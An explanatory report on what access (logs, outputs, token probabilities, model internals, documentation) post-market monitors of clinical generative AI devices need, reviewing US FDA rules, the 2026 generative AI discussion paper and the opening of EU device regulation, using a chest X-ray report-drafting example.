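# What Internal Access Post-Market Monitors of Clinical Generative Models Need

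## What is a clinical generative model, and who can see inside it?

A clinical generative model produces text, images or other content for use in patient care. One drafts a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. Others summarize a hospital stay, write up a consultation from a recording, or talk with a patient about medication. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health-care AI products as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and tools for paperwork such as insurance pre-authorization can fall outside that group.

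Clinical generative models that are medical devices are usually software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that has its own medical purpose rather than only running a piece of hardware. An insulin dose calculator on a phone is SaMD, but the code that moves a CT scanner's table is not. A device's manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the finished product. The manufacturer of a generative device often did not build its most important part, the foundation model, which is a large general model that many products run on. FDA observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, a 2024 briefing for its advisory committee, that foundation models usually come from a different company than the application, and that their developers generally do not intend them as medical devices. In FDA's example, one foundation model could underlie both a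 tool that finds tumor tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

This arrangement complicates post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and analysis of evidence on a device's safety and performance once it is in use. A monitor is anyone who checks a device after sale, including the manufacturer, a hospital, a regulator or an independent evaluator. Most monitors can see the text the model produces. How much more they need to see depends on what can go wrong and where the evidence would appear.

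### How a generative device differs from an image classifier

An ordinary image classifier's errors are easy to count. The classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, such as 0.82 for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Anyone with 1,000 images whose diagnoses are known can set a threshold and count the misses and false alarms. The same image will normally get the same score next week. FDA described such models as generally reproducible, even where nobody can fully explain them.

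A foundation model inside the device does not change this by itself. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, which FDA cleared for sale in September 2026, runs on a foundation model but outputs suspected abnormalities and their locations, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A monitor can score that output like any classifier's. Aidoc's First Read takes the same kind of image but generates preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Errors in that text are harder to count.

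A generative device can accept free text, or text and images together, in combinations that nobody tried during development. For example, a report-drafting tool may take in an X-ray, the clinician's typed reason for the exam and the patient's previous report. A typo in the reason or a misfiled previous report can change the draft, and no test set covers every such case.

The outputs also vary, for a reason that matters later. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and moves on. If *x* stands for the image and the prompt, and *y* for a draft of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole draft is

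$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The software may draw tokens at random according to these probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.97 will then be replaced by another in about 3 of every 100 runs on the same image, and in a radiology report that token may be the "no" in "no pneumothorax". Always taking the most probable token removes most of this variation, but the draft can still be wrong.

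Finally, there is often no single correct answer. One radiologist may write that the lungs are clear while another lists six structures and calls each of them normal, and both reports are fine. A third report may read just as well but omit a small nodule. A draft may also contain a hallucination, which is fluent output that the input or the facts do not support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that the patient never had. Someone has to define what an error is before anyone can count errors. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that FDA has suggested two possible standards for judging such outputs, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. Both need people, so they are expensive to apply every month.

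### One report, from image to record

A hypothetical hospital group uses a tool that drafts 10,000 chest X-ray reports a month. A manufacturer sells the tool, but another company, the model developer, owns the foundation model inside it and runs that model on its own servers. The tool reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests from one company's software to another's. If one draft in a hundred contained a serious mistake, the group would receive 100 such drafts a month, and nothing on the page would distinguish them from the rest.

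A technologist takes the X-ray and the image goes into the hospital's archive. From there a copy goes to the manufacturer's software, along with the reason for the exam ("cough and fever, pneumonia?") and perhaps the last report. The hospital knows the most about the patient at this step and every later one.

The manufacturer's software assembles the prompt. It resizes the image, removes the patient's name, adds instructions on style and format, and inserts any text it has retrieved from earlier records. The manufacturer can see all of these steps, but the hospital usually can't see any of them. If the software retrieves the wrong prior report, the radiologist sees only the resulting output.

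The request then goes to the developer's servers. The model converts the image and text into long lists of numbers, its hidden states, and transforms them layer by layer until it has a probability for every possible next token. It repeats this for each token of the draft. These numbers exist only briefly on the developer's machines, and most are lost unless the developer stores them. A contract for handling health data may forbid it to keep even the request. The developer also can't see the patient and normally won't learn whether the draft was any good.

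The developer can also add its own instructions and filters around the model. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the law firm Hall Render, lists refusals, content policies, output formatting and version control among the safety-critical characteristics that a third-party model may influence, and notes that the device's sponsor may have limited access to proprietary information about the model. If the tool returns an empty draft for an X-ray of an injured child, the manufacturer cannot easily tell whether the model refused, a filter activated or a server failed. The developer can also change the hosted model without telling its users, which is called a silent update, unless the manufacturer has pinned a fixed version, and pinned versions are eventually retired.

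The model returns a draft report as text. The manufacturer's software checks the format and passes the draft to the radiologist, who corrects it and signs. The corrections are probably the easiest evidence of error to collect, but a hospital loses them if it stores only the signed report. They are also imperfect evidence, because a radiologist in a hurry may leave a mistake in place or reword a sentence that was correct. The signed report goes into the patient's record, where a CT scan or a biopsy may later show whether the draft or the correction was right. Only the hospital sees those results, unless its contract requires it to share them with the manufacturer.

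The regulator sees none of this traffic as it happens. It has only the manufacturer's filings from before sale and any later reports of harm or malfunction that reach it. So no party in the chain has all three of a draft, the probabilities the model computed in generating it, and the patient's outcome.

### Five kinds of access

What a monitor can find out depends on which of these materials it can get. The table lists five kinds of access, and a monitor can have any combination of them.

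| Kind of access | What the monitor gets | In the chest X-ray example | Who has it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log access | The stored record of real use: inputs, prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, version labels, user edits | Last month's 10,000 drafts, the prompts behind them, the signed reports | Manufacturer has prompts and drafts; hospital has edits |
| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Running 500 old X-rays again and comparing the drafts | Manufacturer; the hospital only through the finished tool |
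| Gray-box access | Black-box access plus the probabilities of the output tokens | The probability of "no" in "no pneumothorax" | Developer; manufacturer if the API returns them |
| White-box access | The inside of the model: weights, hidden states, attention patterns, gradients | The numbers computed from the image before the first word of the draft | Developer |
| Documentation access | Information about the model: training data, internal tests, change history | Whether the training data included children's X-rays | Developer; others get what it chooses to share |

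Among the white-box entries, weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Attention patterns record how strongly the model draws on each part of the input as it produces each token. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.

The scheme comes mostly from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took the color terms from security and software testing and added "outside-the-box" access, called documentation access in the table. The paper defines gray-box access more broadly than the table does, as a range of limited views of a model's workings that can include some of its inner activations. The table uses gray-box only for token probabilities, because a vendor can return those in an ordinary API response, whereas hidden states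 require a different arrangement. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

The scheme has no separate category for log access and places deployment details under outside-the-box access. It was written for audits, which mostly test what a model could do. A post-market monitor has to find out what a device did to particular patients last month, and anyone doing that would start with the record of use.

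Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access partly because there are too many possible inputs to try, so testers fall back on hunches about which ones matter and miss rare failures. Testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model it surrounds, which is the manufacturer's problem with the empty draft. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, including input/output auditing, and they call the claim unsubstantiated. But their own evidence relies on deliberate attacks, fine-tuning and the study of general-purpose models. Picking out the 100 bad drafts among 10,000 is a different task, and experiments on that task are needed to determine whether access to internals helps.

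Definitions of these terms vary across technical papers, so readers should check how each paper uses them. Some authors call a method black-box if it needs only what an API returns, including token probabilities where available. Others reserve the term for methods that use text alone. A result for "black-box" error detection may therefore depend on token probabilities that a given hospital or manufacturer cannot get.

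### What commercial APIs return

An API returns what its owner chooses to return, which includes the generated text and some metadata, such as the model name and a token count. In 2025, the three largest US vendors differed in whether they also offered log-probabilities (the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so −0.03 corresponds to a probability of about 0.97). OpenAI's API supplied them on request for its standard chat models, for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives at each position, but not for its reasoning models. Google offered a similar option for some Gemini models, and Anthropic did not offer one.

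Reasoning models produce a long intermediate text before they answer. By the second half of 2025, all three vendors were returning mainly summaries of that text for their newest models. The text can be informative, but even the full version is output, so a monitor that reads it still has only black-box access.

None of the three returned the hidden states of its flagship models or let customers download the weights. Vendors do sell "embeddings", lists of numbers that represent a piece of text, but these generally come from a separate model built for search and comparison. They therefore contain no information about how the report-drafting model produced a particular draft, though they are easily mistaken for hidden states.

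All three vendors have since replaced those models, and the available options depend more on the model version than on the vendor. The 2025 pattern is a guide to what a manufacturer should ask about, but only the current documentation for the exact version in its device can confirm what access it will have in December 2026. The manufacturer should check reasoning models with particular care, because upgrading to a stronger model may remove the token probabilities its monitoring relied on. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) on its own servers doesn't depend on a vendor for these options and has white-box access from the first day.

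### Which generative devices have authorization

As of September 2026, the US FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorized one that used generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive. The publication wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

An apparent counterexample comes from the California company UpDoc (2026). In June it announced FDA clearance for what it describes, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, as the first SaMD with patient-facing large language models. That day, the consultancy Innolitics wrote in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that it could not yet tell whether UpDoc meant file K253281 or a newer one. By August, Innolitics was citing K253281 as proof that a narrow language-model function can be cleared.

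FDA's records confirm part of this account. Its database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, shows that the agency cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025 and filed it under "Calculator, Drug Dose". A 510(k) is the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the product helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chat or voice, partly through a "Conversation Service" component. The software then computes the dose from the clinician's plan.

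The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a manufacturer make listed changes without a new submission. Every change under the plan must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, lists voice and chat entry as a key difference from the older device and reports no clinical testing. Neither the letter nor the summary mentions a language model.

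The records establish that the device is conversational and uses a fixed calculation. The evidence that it uses a language model is the company's word and 2024 press reports, cited by Innolitics, that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models. The company and the government may both be right. In 2024 FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative methods are integral to its output or functionality. A model that only gathers readings and passes on a dose computed elsewhere might not qualify. This is a guess at FDA's reasoning, which the clearance documents do not give. The distinction is debatable anyway, because if the model records a spoken "one fifty" as 115, the fixed formula will give the wrong dose even though it works correctly. Innolitics also sees the main risk in whether the model extracts and routes the right facts.

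FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices does not settle the question. As of mid-2025, the agency warned that the list was not comprehensive and was based mainly on AI-related terms in the summaries of authorized devices, so a device whose summary avoids those terms could easily be missing. FDA also said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models. For now, an outside monitor has little public information about UpDoc. As Innolitics notes, the public file does not identify a foundation model, model version or prompt. The changes FDA authorized in advance cover default values, insulin products, dosing features, the interface and ways of entering data, but not replacing a language model.

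As of September, FDA had also not authorized any tool that drafts X-ray reports with a generative model, so the running example has no legally marketed equivalent in the US yet. The nearest products hold a breakthrough designation, which gives a developer closer contact with FDA and priority in review but does not permit sale. Aidoc's First Read has one, and Harrison.ai announced its own that November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A cleared product can also automate reporting without FDA counting it as generative. DeepHealth's breast ultrasound tool automates reporting, according to Reuter (2026) in *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*, and FDA cleared it weeks before the statement that no generative device had authorization.

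Some generative models reach patients and clinicians without premarket review. Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said it needed no premarket submission. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorization requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". For products like these, most of the evidence will come from use after release.

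Stakeholders disagree about who should gather that evidence. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA's request for views on generative devices drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and device firms. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. In the chest X-ray example, however, the tool has two makers, and the one legally responsible for the device may have only API access to the model.

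## What does US law require after sale, and what has the FDA proposed for generative devices?

US law places nearly every duty after sale on the manufacturer of the finished device, whether or not that company controls the foundation model inside it. The current duties predate generative AI, and most begin only when somebody notices a problem. In August 2026, the FDA raised the idea of more active monitoring for generative devices, but so far it has only asked for opinions.

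### Reports, complaints and surveillance orders

The medical device reporting rule (Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations) sets the deadlines for adverse event reports. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five work days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Hospitals have ten work days to report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer alone if they know who it is. They do not have to report malfunctions.

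Suppose a draft in the chest X-ray example reads "no pneumothorax" for a patient who has one. If the radiologist signs it and the patient is seriously harmed, the hospital must report the injury if someone traces it to the draft. If the radiologist corrects the sentence before signing, nobody is hurt and the hospital does not have to report the error. The manufacturer might have to, but only if it learns of the correction and the mistake counts as a malfunction, which the rule defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A pump that stops pumping clearly meets that definition, but a drafting tool that FDA authorized with a known error rate of 1% is arguably performing to specification when one draft in a hundred is wrong.

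Complaints fall under the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), which took effect in February 2026 and makes the international standard ISO 13485 part of US law. A manufacturer must evaluate every complaint and record why if it does not investigate one. FDA inspectors can read these records. A radiologist who emails to report that a draft report cites a comparison with a scan that never took place has made a complaint, but one who only deletes the sentence generally has not, because a complaint must allege a deficiency to someone. Manufacturers must also gather feedback on devices in use, but they can decide how, and the standard does not require them to collect every edit.

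Another gap is that a design change triggers verification after release under the QMSR, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete modification (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A silent update wouldn't prompt verification either if the manufacturer didn't know about it.

ISO 13485 comes close to prohibiting silent updates. Where applicable, a manufacturer's purchasing terms must include a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether the purchased product still meets the manufacturer's requirements. But this duty falls on the manufacturer, so a model developer that offers every customer the same API terms can decline to sign. The QMSR also exempts companies that make only components. If the developer declines, the manufacturer can look for another supplier, host an open-weight model itself, or argue that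 the clause doesn't apply.

FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device in use, under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The power covers moderate- and high-risk devices (classes II and III) that meet at least one of four conditions:

- a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences
- FDA expects significant use in children
- the device stays in the body for more than a year
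- the device sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility

A tool that drafts X-ray reports could plausibly meet the first condition. After an order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to begin the study. A hosted model can change in that time, so the study could easily examine a different model from the one that prompted the order.

Special controls look more promising. FDA writes these requirements for one type of class II device, often when it authorizes the first device of that type, and the statute allows them to include post-market surveillance. For example, manufacturers of software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs must have a protocol describing how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA could write monitoring duties for the first report-drafting tool it authorizes, and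 later tools of the same type would also have to meet them.

### Changes that FDA authorizes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. A PCCP, such as the one FDA cleared with UpDoc's device, lets the manufacturer make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, and Congress gave FDA explicit authority for them in 2022.

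FDA (2024) guidance recommends that these plans include three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a pneumothorax detector on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of cases on a fixed test set. The manufacturer must carry out each change exactly as planned, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

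That works well when the manufacturer decides what will change. A manufacturer that rents its foundation model can write "replace the current version with the developer's next one, if it passes our tests", but it cannot describe how that version will differ. Hall Render sees a tension here and asks how PCCPs could accommodate updates to foundation models, retrieval or prompts. The plan would have to rely almost entirely on the tests, which only cover failures that someone thought to test for.

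A PCCP can also include a plan for telling hospitals when a device has changed. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reports on a study of authorized PCCPs in which 74% reported a plan for notifying users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% used notices in the interface, and 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital that relies on labeling alone may have to compare two versions of a manual to learn that its device has changed. These notices come from the manufacturer, which cannot pass on information that the model developer never gave it.

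### Clinical software that escapes these duties

These duties apply only to medical devices, and in 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of health software from that category, including administrative software and some decision support. Decision-support software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyze a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device, and it must work from medical information, such as notes, lab results and guidelines. It must also offer its recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

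FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers, among other things, whether the software is meant to support a professional's judgment or replace it. In the update, FDA also relaxed an earlier position, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

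The chest X-ray tool remains a device because it analyzes an image. A language model that reads a chart and suggests an antibiotic to a doctor could fall outside the device definition if it shows the lab results and the guideline passage behind the suggestion. A tool that turns a radiologist's dictated findings into a tidy report could also fall outside it, since the tool never processes the image. A chatbot that gives the same antibiotic advice to a patient does not qualify for this exclusion.

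The condition about independent review is hard to apply to generative models because a model can write a convincing rationale that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor who reviews that rationale may not be reviewing the actual basis for the recommendation. If the software does qualify, nobody has to report its wrong recommendations to FDA, and a hospital that wants logs or notice of updates has to negotiate for them.

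### The lifecycle draft

FDA has also proposed recommendations for AI devices in general in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft guidance that covers a device from design through use. The draft includes performance monitoring plans, in which a manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, detect changes in the model's performance, look for causes such as a shift in inputs, and deploy a correction. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, describes a robust plan as a possible risk control in the premarket submission. According to RAPS, the American College of Radiology complained that the draft encourages post-market monitoring but doesn't require it.

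The guidance is probably still a draft. FDA's copy is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and half a dozen law-firm alerts on FDA's AI policy from August and September 2026 cite no final version. This evidence is weak, so a manufacturer should check FDA's guidance database before relying on it. The guidance's status matters less for access than it might seem, because even final FDA guidance is generally a recommendation.

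In autumn 2025, the FDA followed the draft with a request for comment on how to measure AI devices in real use. The request covered ways to identify and address performance drift, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA expressly left open whether the ideas in it fall within the agency's existing legal authority or would need new legislation. Lenz thinks the suggestions for review before sale fit existing processes, while the monitoring ideas may require new authority.

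Formal policy may not come soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, compares the new discussion paper with FDA's first one on AI devices, which came out in 2019. An action plan followed in 2021, and the key guidance took years more.

Under the new paper's approach, the amount of evidence and monitoring would depend on risk. FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid, with one axis for the function's activity and the other for the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along the activity axis. A function can provide information without directing action, such as a score for future heart trouble; provide information that directs action, such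 as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; act under a professional's supervision; or act autonomously. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision, because an error would likely do less harm.

The drafting tool is hard to place on the grid because its draft is only information until a radiologist signs it, but a draft that reads "right lower lobe pneumonia" comes close to assigning a diagnosis, which is one of FDA's examples of taking action. The placement could determine how many drafts a clinician has to review each month. Covington notes that FDA hasn't said how much monitoring any part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes.

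### Three ways to monitor, and the access they need

The FDA describes re-benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and monitoring for drift. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains most clearly how each would work. None of these methods, as the firm describes them, requires token probabilities or hidden states, but each requires something that a manufacturer or hospital may lack.

Re-benchmarking means running the device again on a fixed set of tests and comparing the scores with thresholds the manufacturer chose in advance. The manufacturer would do this on a schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the underlying model. Black-box access is enough to run the tests, but if the developer updates the model without telling the manufacturer, only a scheduled test can catch the change. With quarterly tests, a model that got worse the day after one test could draft reports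 for three months before the next, which is about 30,000 reports in the running example. Innolitics proposed nightly tests in 2024 and asked FDA whether these would be enough to catch unannounced changes to a vendor's model.

For clinician review, qualified and independent clinicians would compare a sample of real inputs and outputs against criteria fixed beforehand. This requires log access, including the images and the original drafts. It also requires a lot of clinicians' time. At the running example's rate of one serious mistake per hundred drafts, reviewers who read 200 drafts a month and never overlook anything would expect to find two. If the true rate doubled to 2%, they would expect four, but the chance of still finding two or fewer would be

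$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.02^{k}\, 0.98^{200-k} \approx 0.24$$

So a month in which serious mistakes had doubled would look no worse than a normal one nearly a quarter of the time. Reviewing 1,000 drafts would cut the chance of finding no more than the usual number (now ten) to about 1%, at five times the cost. Both figures are optimistic because real reviewers also miss some mistakes.

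Drift monitoring would look for falling performance linked to changes in the patients, the data environment or the model's components. The hospital can see some of these changes. For example, if the group buys portable X-ray machines and starts sending images from intensive care, anyone with the logs can measure how the inputs differ. A change in the model's components appears in the logs only if the API returns an accurate version label. FDA would have manufacturers set their analyses and thresholds in advance, presumably so that nobody chooses a threshold after seeing the results.

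FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", software that automatically checks the device's outputs, could do some of this work, and how to evaluate them. A second model could read all 10,000 drafts for much less than a panel of radiologists would charge, but it could make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both run on the same foundation model. For testing before sale, FDA suggests that expert adjudicators be independent of the manufacturer and the model developer, including when the adjudicator is a language model. Similar independence would make sense for monitoring after sale.

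### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

FDA asks whether, in some circumstances, it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterward. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale measures one model version on one test population, months before launch, and so cannot find failures that arise later. Such studies can also bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells engineering and regulatory services to companies that make these devices. Its point about testing a single version is still right, especially for a model that someone other than the manufacturer can replace.

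Lenz is more skeptical that FDA will go through with it. An earlier FDA guidance said that data collected after sale could help resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device center has been reluctant to leave those questions until after sale. FDA has also faced pressure to reduce premarket review of conventional AI. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* announced a petition to exempt some radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket notification, under conditions set out in the petition.

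With API access, a manufacturer can promise to re-benchmark the model on a schedule, but it can't promise to supply data on patients' outcomes or report every model change, because those depend on the hospital and the developer. In this trade, FDA would give up evidence it can demand before sale for evidence the manufacturer may be unable to collect. That seems reasonable only if the manufacturer first shows contracts that secure the logs, the outcome data and notice of model changes. Any failure could also harm patients before it was discovered, so the case for the trade is weaker for functions near the dangerous corner of the grid.

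### Changes made by the model developer

FDA asks separately about changes that a third-party developer makes to a foundation model. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency distinguishes these from the manufacturer's own updates and from ongoing evolution of the model. It is considering controls ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change is deployed.

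Advance authorization makes little sense for a change that the manufacturer discovers afterward. Covington reports that FDA is therefore asking about contractual arrangements and technical controls for detecting and responding to such updates. A contract could require 90 days' notice and a pinned version in the meantime. A manufacturer could also route every request through its own software and block any response whose version label it has not approved, which works as long as the label is accurate. Hall Render advises companies to look at versioning, audit rights, update notices and incident response in their model supplier agreements. Large manufacturers can probably get some of these terms, but a startup that accounts for a tiny share of a developer's revenue has much less bargaining power.

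### A confidential file on the foundation model

The voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File is the proposal that deals most directly with access. Under FDA's existing master file program, a supplier can give the agency confidential information that a device manufacturer then cites in its own application. A foundation model developer could file a description of its model once, and every manufacturer building on that model could cite it with the developer's permission.

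The file might describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its supported uses, its known limitations and the ways it fails. It might also include results on health-care benchmarks and for patient subgroups, safety guardrails, commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available. Accepting the file would not mean that FDA had authorized the model, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

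This would give the FDA access to the documentation, but would not necessarily give the manufacturer any, since it could cite the file without reading it. Suppose the developer discloses that its training data included almost no X-rays of children. An FDA reviewer could ask for extra evidence on pediatric use. The manufacturer, which has to decide how many pediatric drafts to sample each month, might never learn the reason for the request, and a hospital would be even less likely to learn it.

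Developers also have little reason to file. In the paper, FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Most foundation model developers don't sell medical devices, and the manufacturer is legally responsible for the finished product whether or not the developer files. Filing takes staff time and gives a regulator details of training data, which developers tend to guard. Innolitics, more hopeful, thinks disclosure could set a developer apart from its rivals. That could happen if manufacturers began choosing models by how easily FDA cleared the devices built on them. But according to Innolitics, the master file program was already suggested in FDA's minutes of a 2024 meeting for a model used inside another company's device. The idea has been available for about two years without becoming standard practice.

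### What the commenters want

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The 2025 request on real-world performance had already exposed the main disagreement, over who should do the monitoring and whether FDA should require it.

Device makers want FDA to use the powers it already has. MedTech Dive reported that in 2025 industry groups and individual companies called for existing quality metrics and a risk-based approach, and opposed universal monitoring requirements. They argued that the QMSR already gives FDA adequate controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The trade group AdvaMed had made a similar case about generative devices specifically, while the American College of Radiology said FDA needed to update its pathways to accommodate the technology (Al-Faruque,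 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

AdvaMed's argument is strong for failures that produce complaints. It is weaker for the kind of error that worries radiologists, a wrong sentence that somebody corrects forty times a week without telling anyone. The existing controls permit a manufacturer to collect those corrections but don't clearly require it.

Hospitals and physicians mostly want manufacturers to handle post-market monitoring. In the 2025 comments, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for reporting, and Vaidya reported that provider groups argued similarly in response to the 2026 paper, citing manufacturers' expertise. Patients called for stronger reporting after sale in the 2025 comments. The number of products may be another reason providers look to manufacturers, since few hospitals could test every one they buy. The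 American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025), writing on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organizations, noted that FDA had authorized most AI-enabled devices within the previous three years. A manufacturer can re-benchmark a device better than a hospital can, but it still needs the hospital's follow-up results. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called more generally for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

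The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, health systems and foundation model providers, supports the grid in principle but objects to how it might be applied. It argues that without objective criteria and worked examples, manufacturers will describe similar devices differently and FDA reviewers will have no common standard. It also fears that the burden will jump sharply between categories, which would encourage companies to design devices to avoid a higher category rather than to reduce risk. The Chamber does not want FDA to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. It contrasts information for a patient to discuss at a future visit with advice to change a medication immediately. It would also replace broad tests of "competency" with tests of the specific tasks a device performs, since a good general score might suggest abilities the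 device doesn't have. Task-specific measures also suit monitoring, because a hospital can learn more from a monthly count of missed pneumothoraces than from a composite score.

The FDA has not chosen among these positions. It has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, health-care institutions, professional societies and others should divide monitoring. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

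### What access US rules secure

US rules provide access to some documentation and limited access to logs, mostly for the FDA. They do not entitle any monitor to gray-box or white-box access to a foundation model.

| Kind of access | Manufacturer | Hospital | FDA | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Complaints; hospital reports of deaths and serious injuries | Nothing beyond its own records | Adverse event reports; complaint files on inspection | Public versions of adverse event reports |
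| Black-box | Whatever its API contract allows | Whatever its purchase contract allows | No standing right | None |
| Gray-box | None | None | None | None |
| White-box | None | None | None | None |
| Documentation | Notice of supplier changes, if the supplier agrees | Labeling; update notices under some PCCPs | The manufacturer's submission; a master file, if a developer submits one | Public summaries |

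Privacy law permits wider log access than hospitals may assume. The federal health privacy rule lets a hospital disclose patient information to a device manufacturer without the patient's authorization for activities related to the quality, safety or effectiveness of an FDA-regulated product, explicitly including post-marketing surveillance. The hospital group could therefore lawfully send the manufacturer its signed reports and follow-up scans, limited to the information needed for that purpose. No federal device rule requires the hospital group to send them or the manufacturer to request them.

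## What does EU law require after sale, and whom does it give access?

EU law requires more of a manufacturer after sale than US law does. The surveillance duties come from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017. From August 2028, the AI Act of 2024 will also require model developers to agree terms on information and technical access with the device manufacturers they supply. Most of the Act's access duties do not apply to medical devices yet, and a pending proposal could remove them before they take effect.

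### Surveillance under the device rules

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Its Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if people use the information it provides to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Rule 11 has a separate test for software that monitors vital signs and puts all other software in class I.

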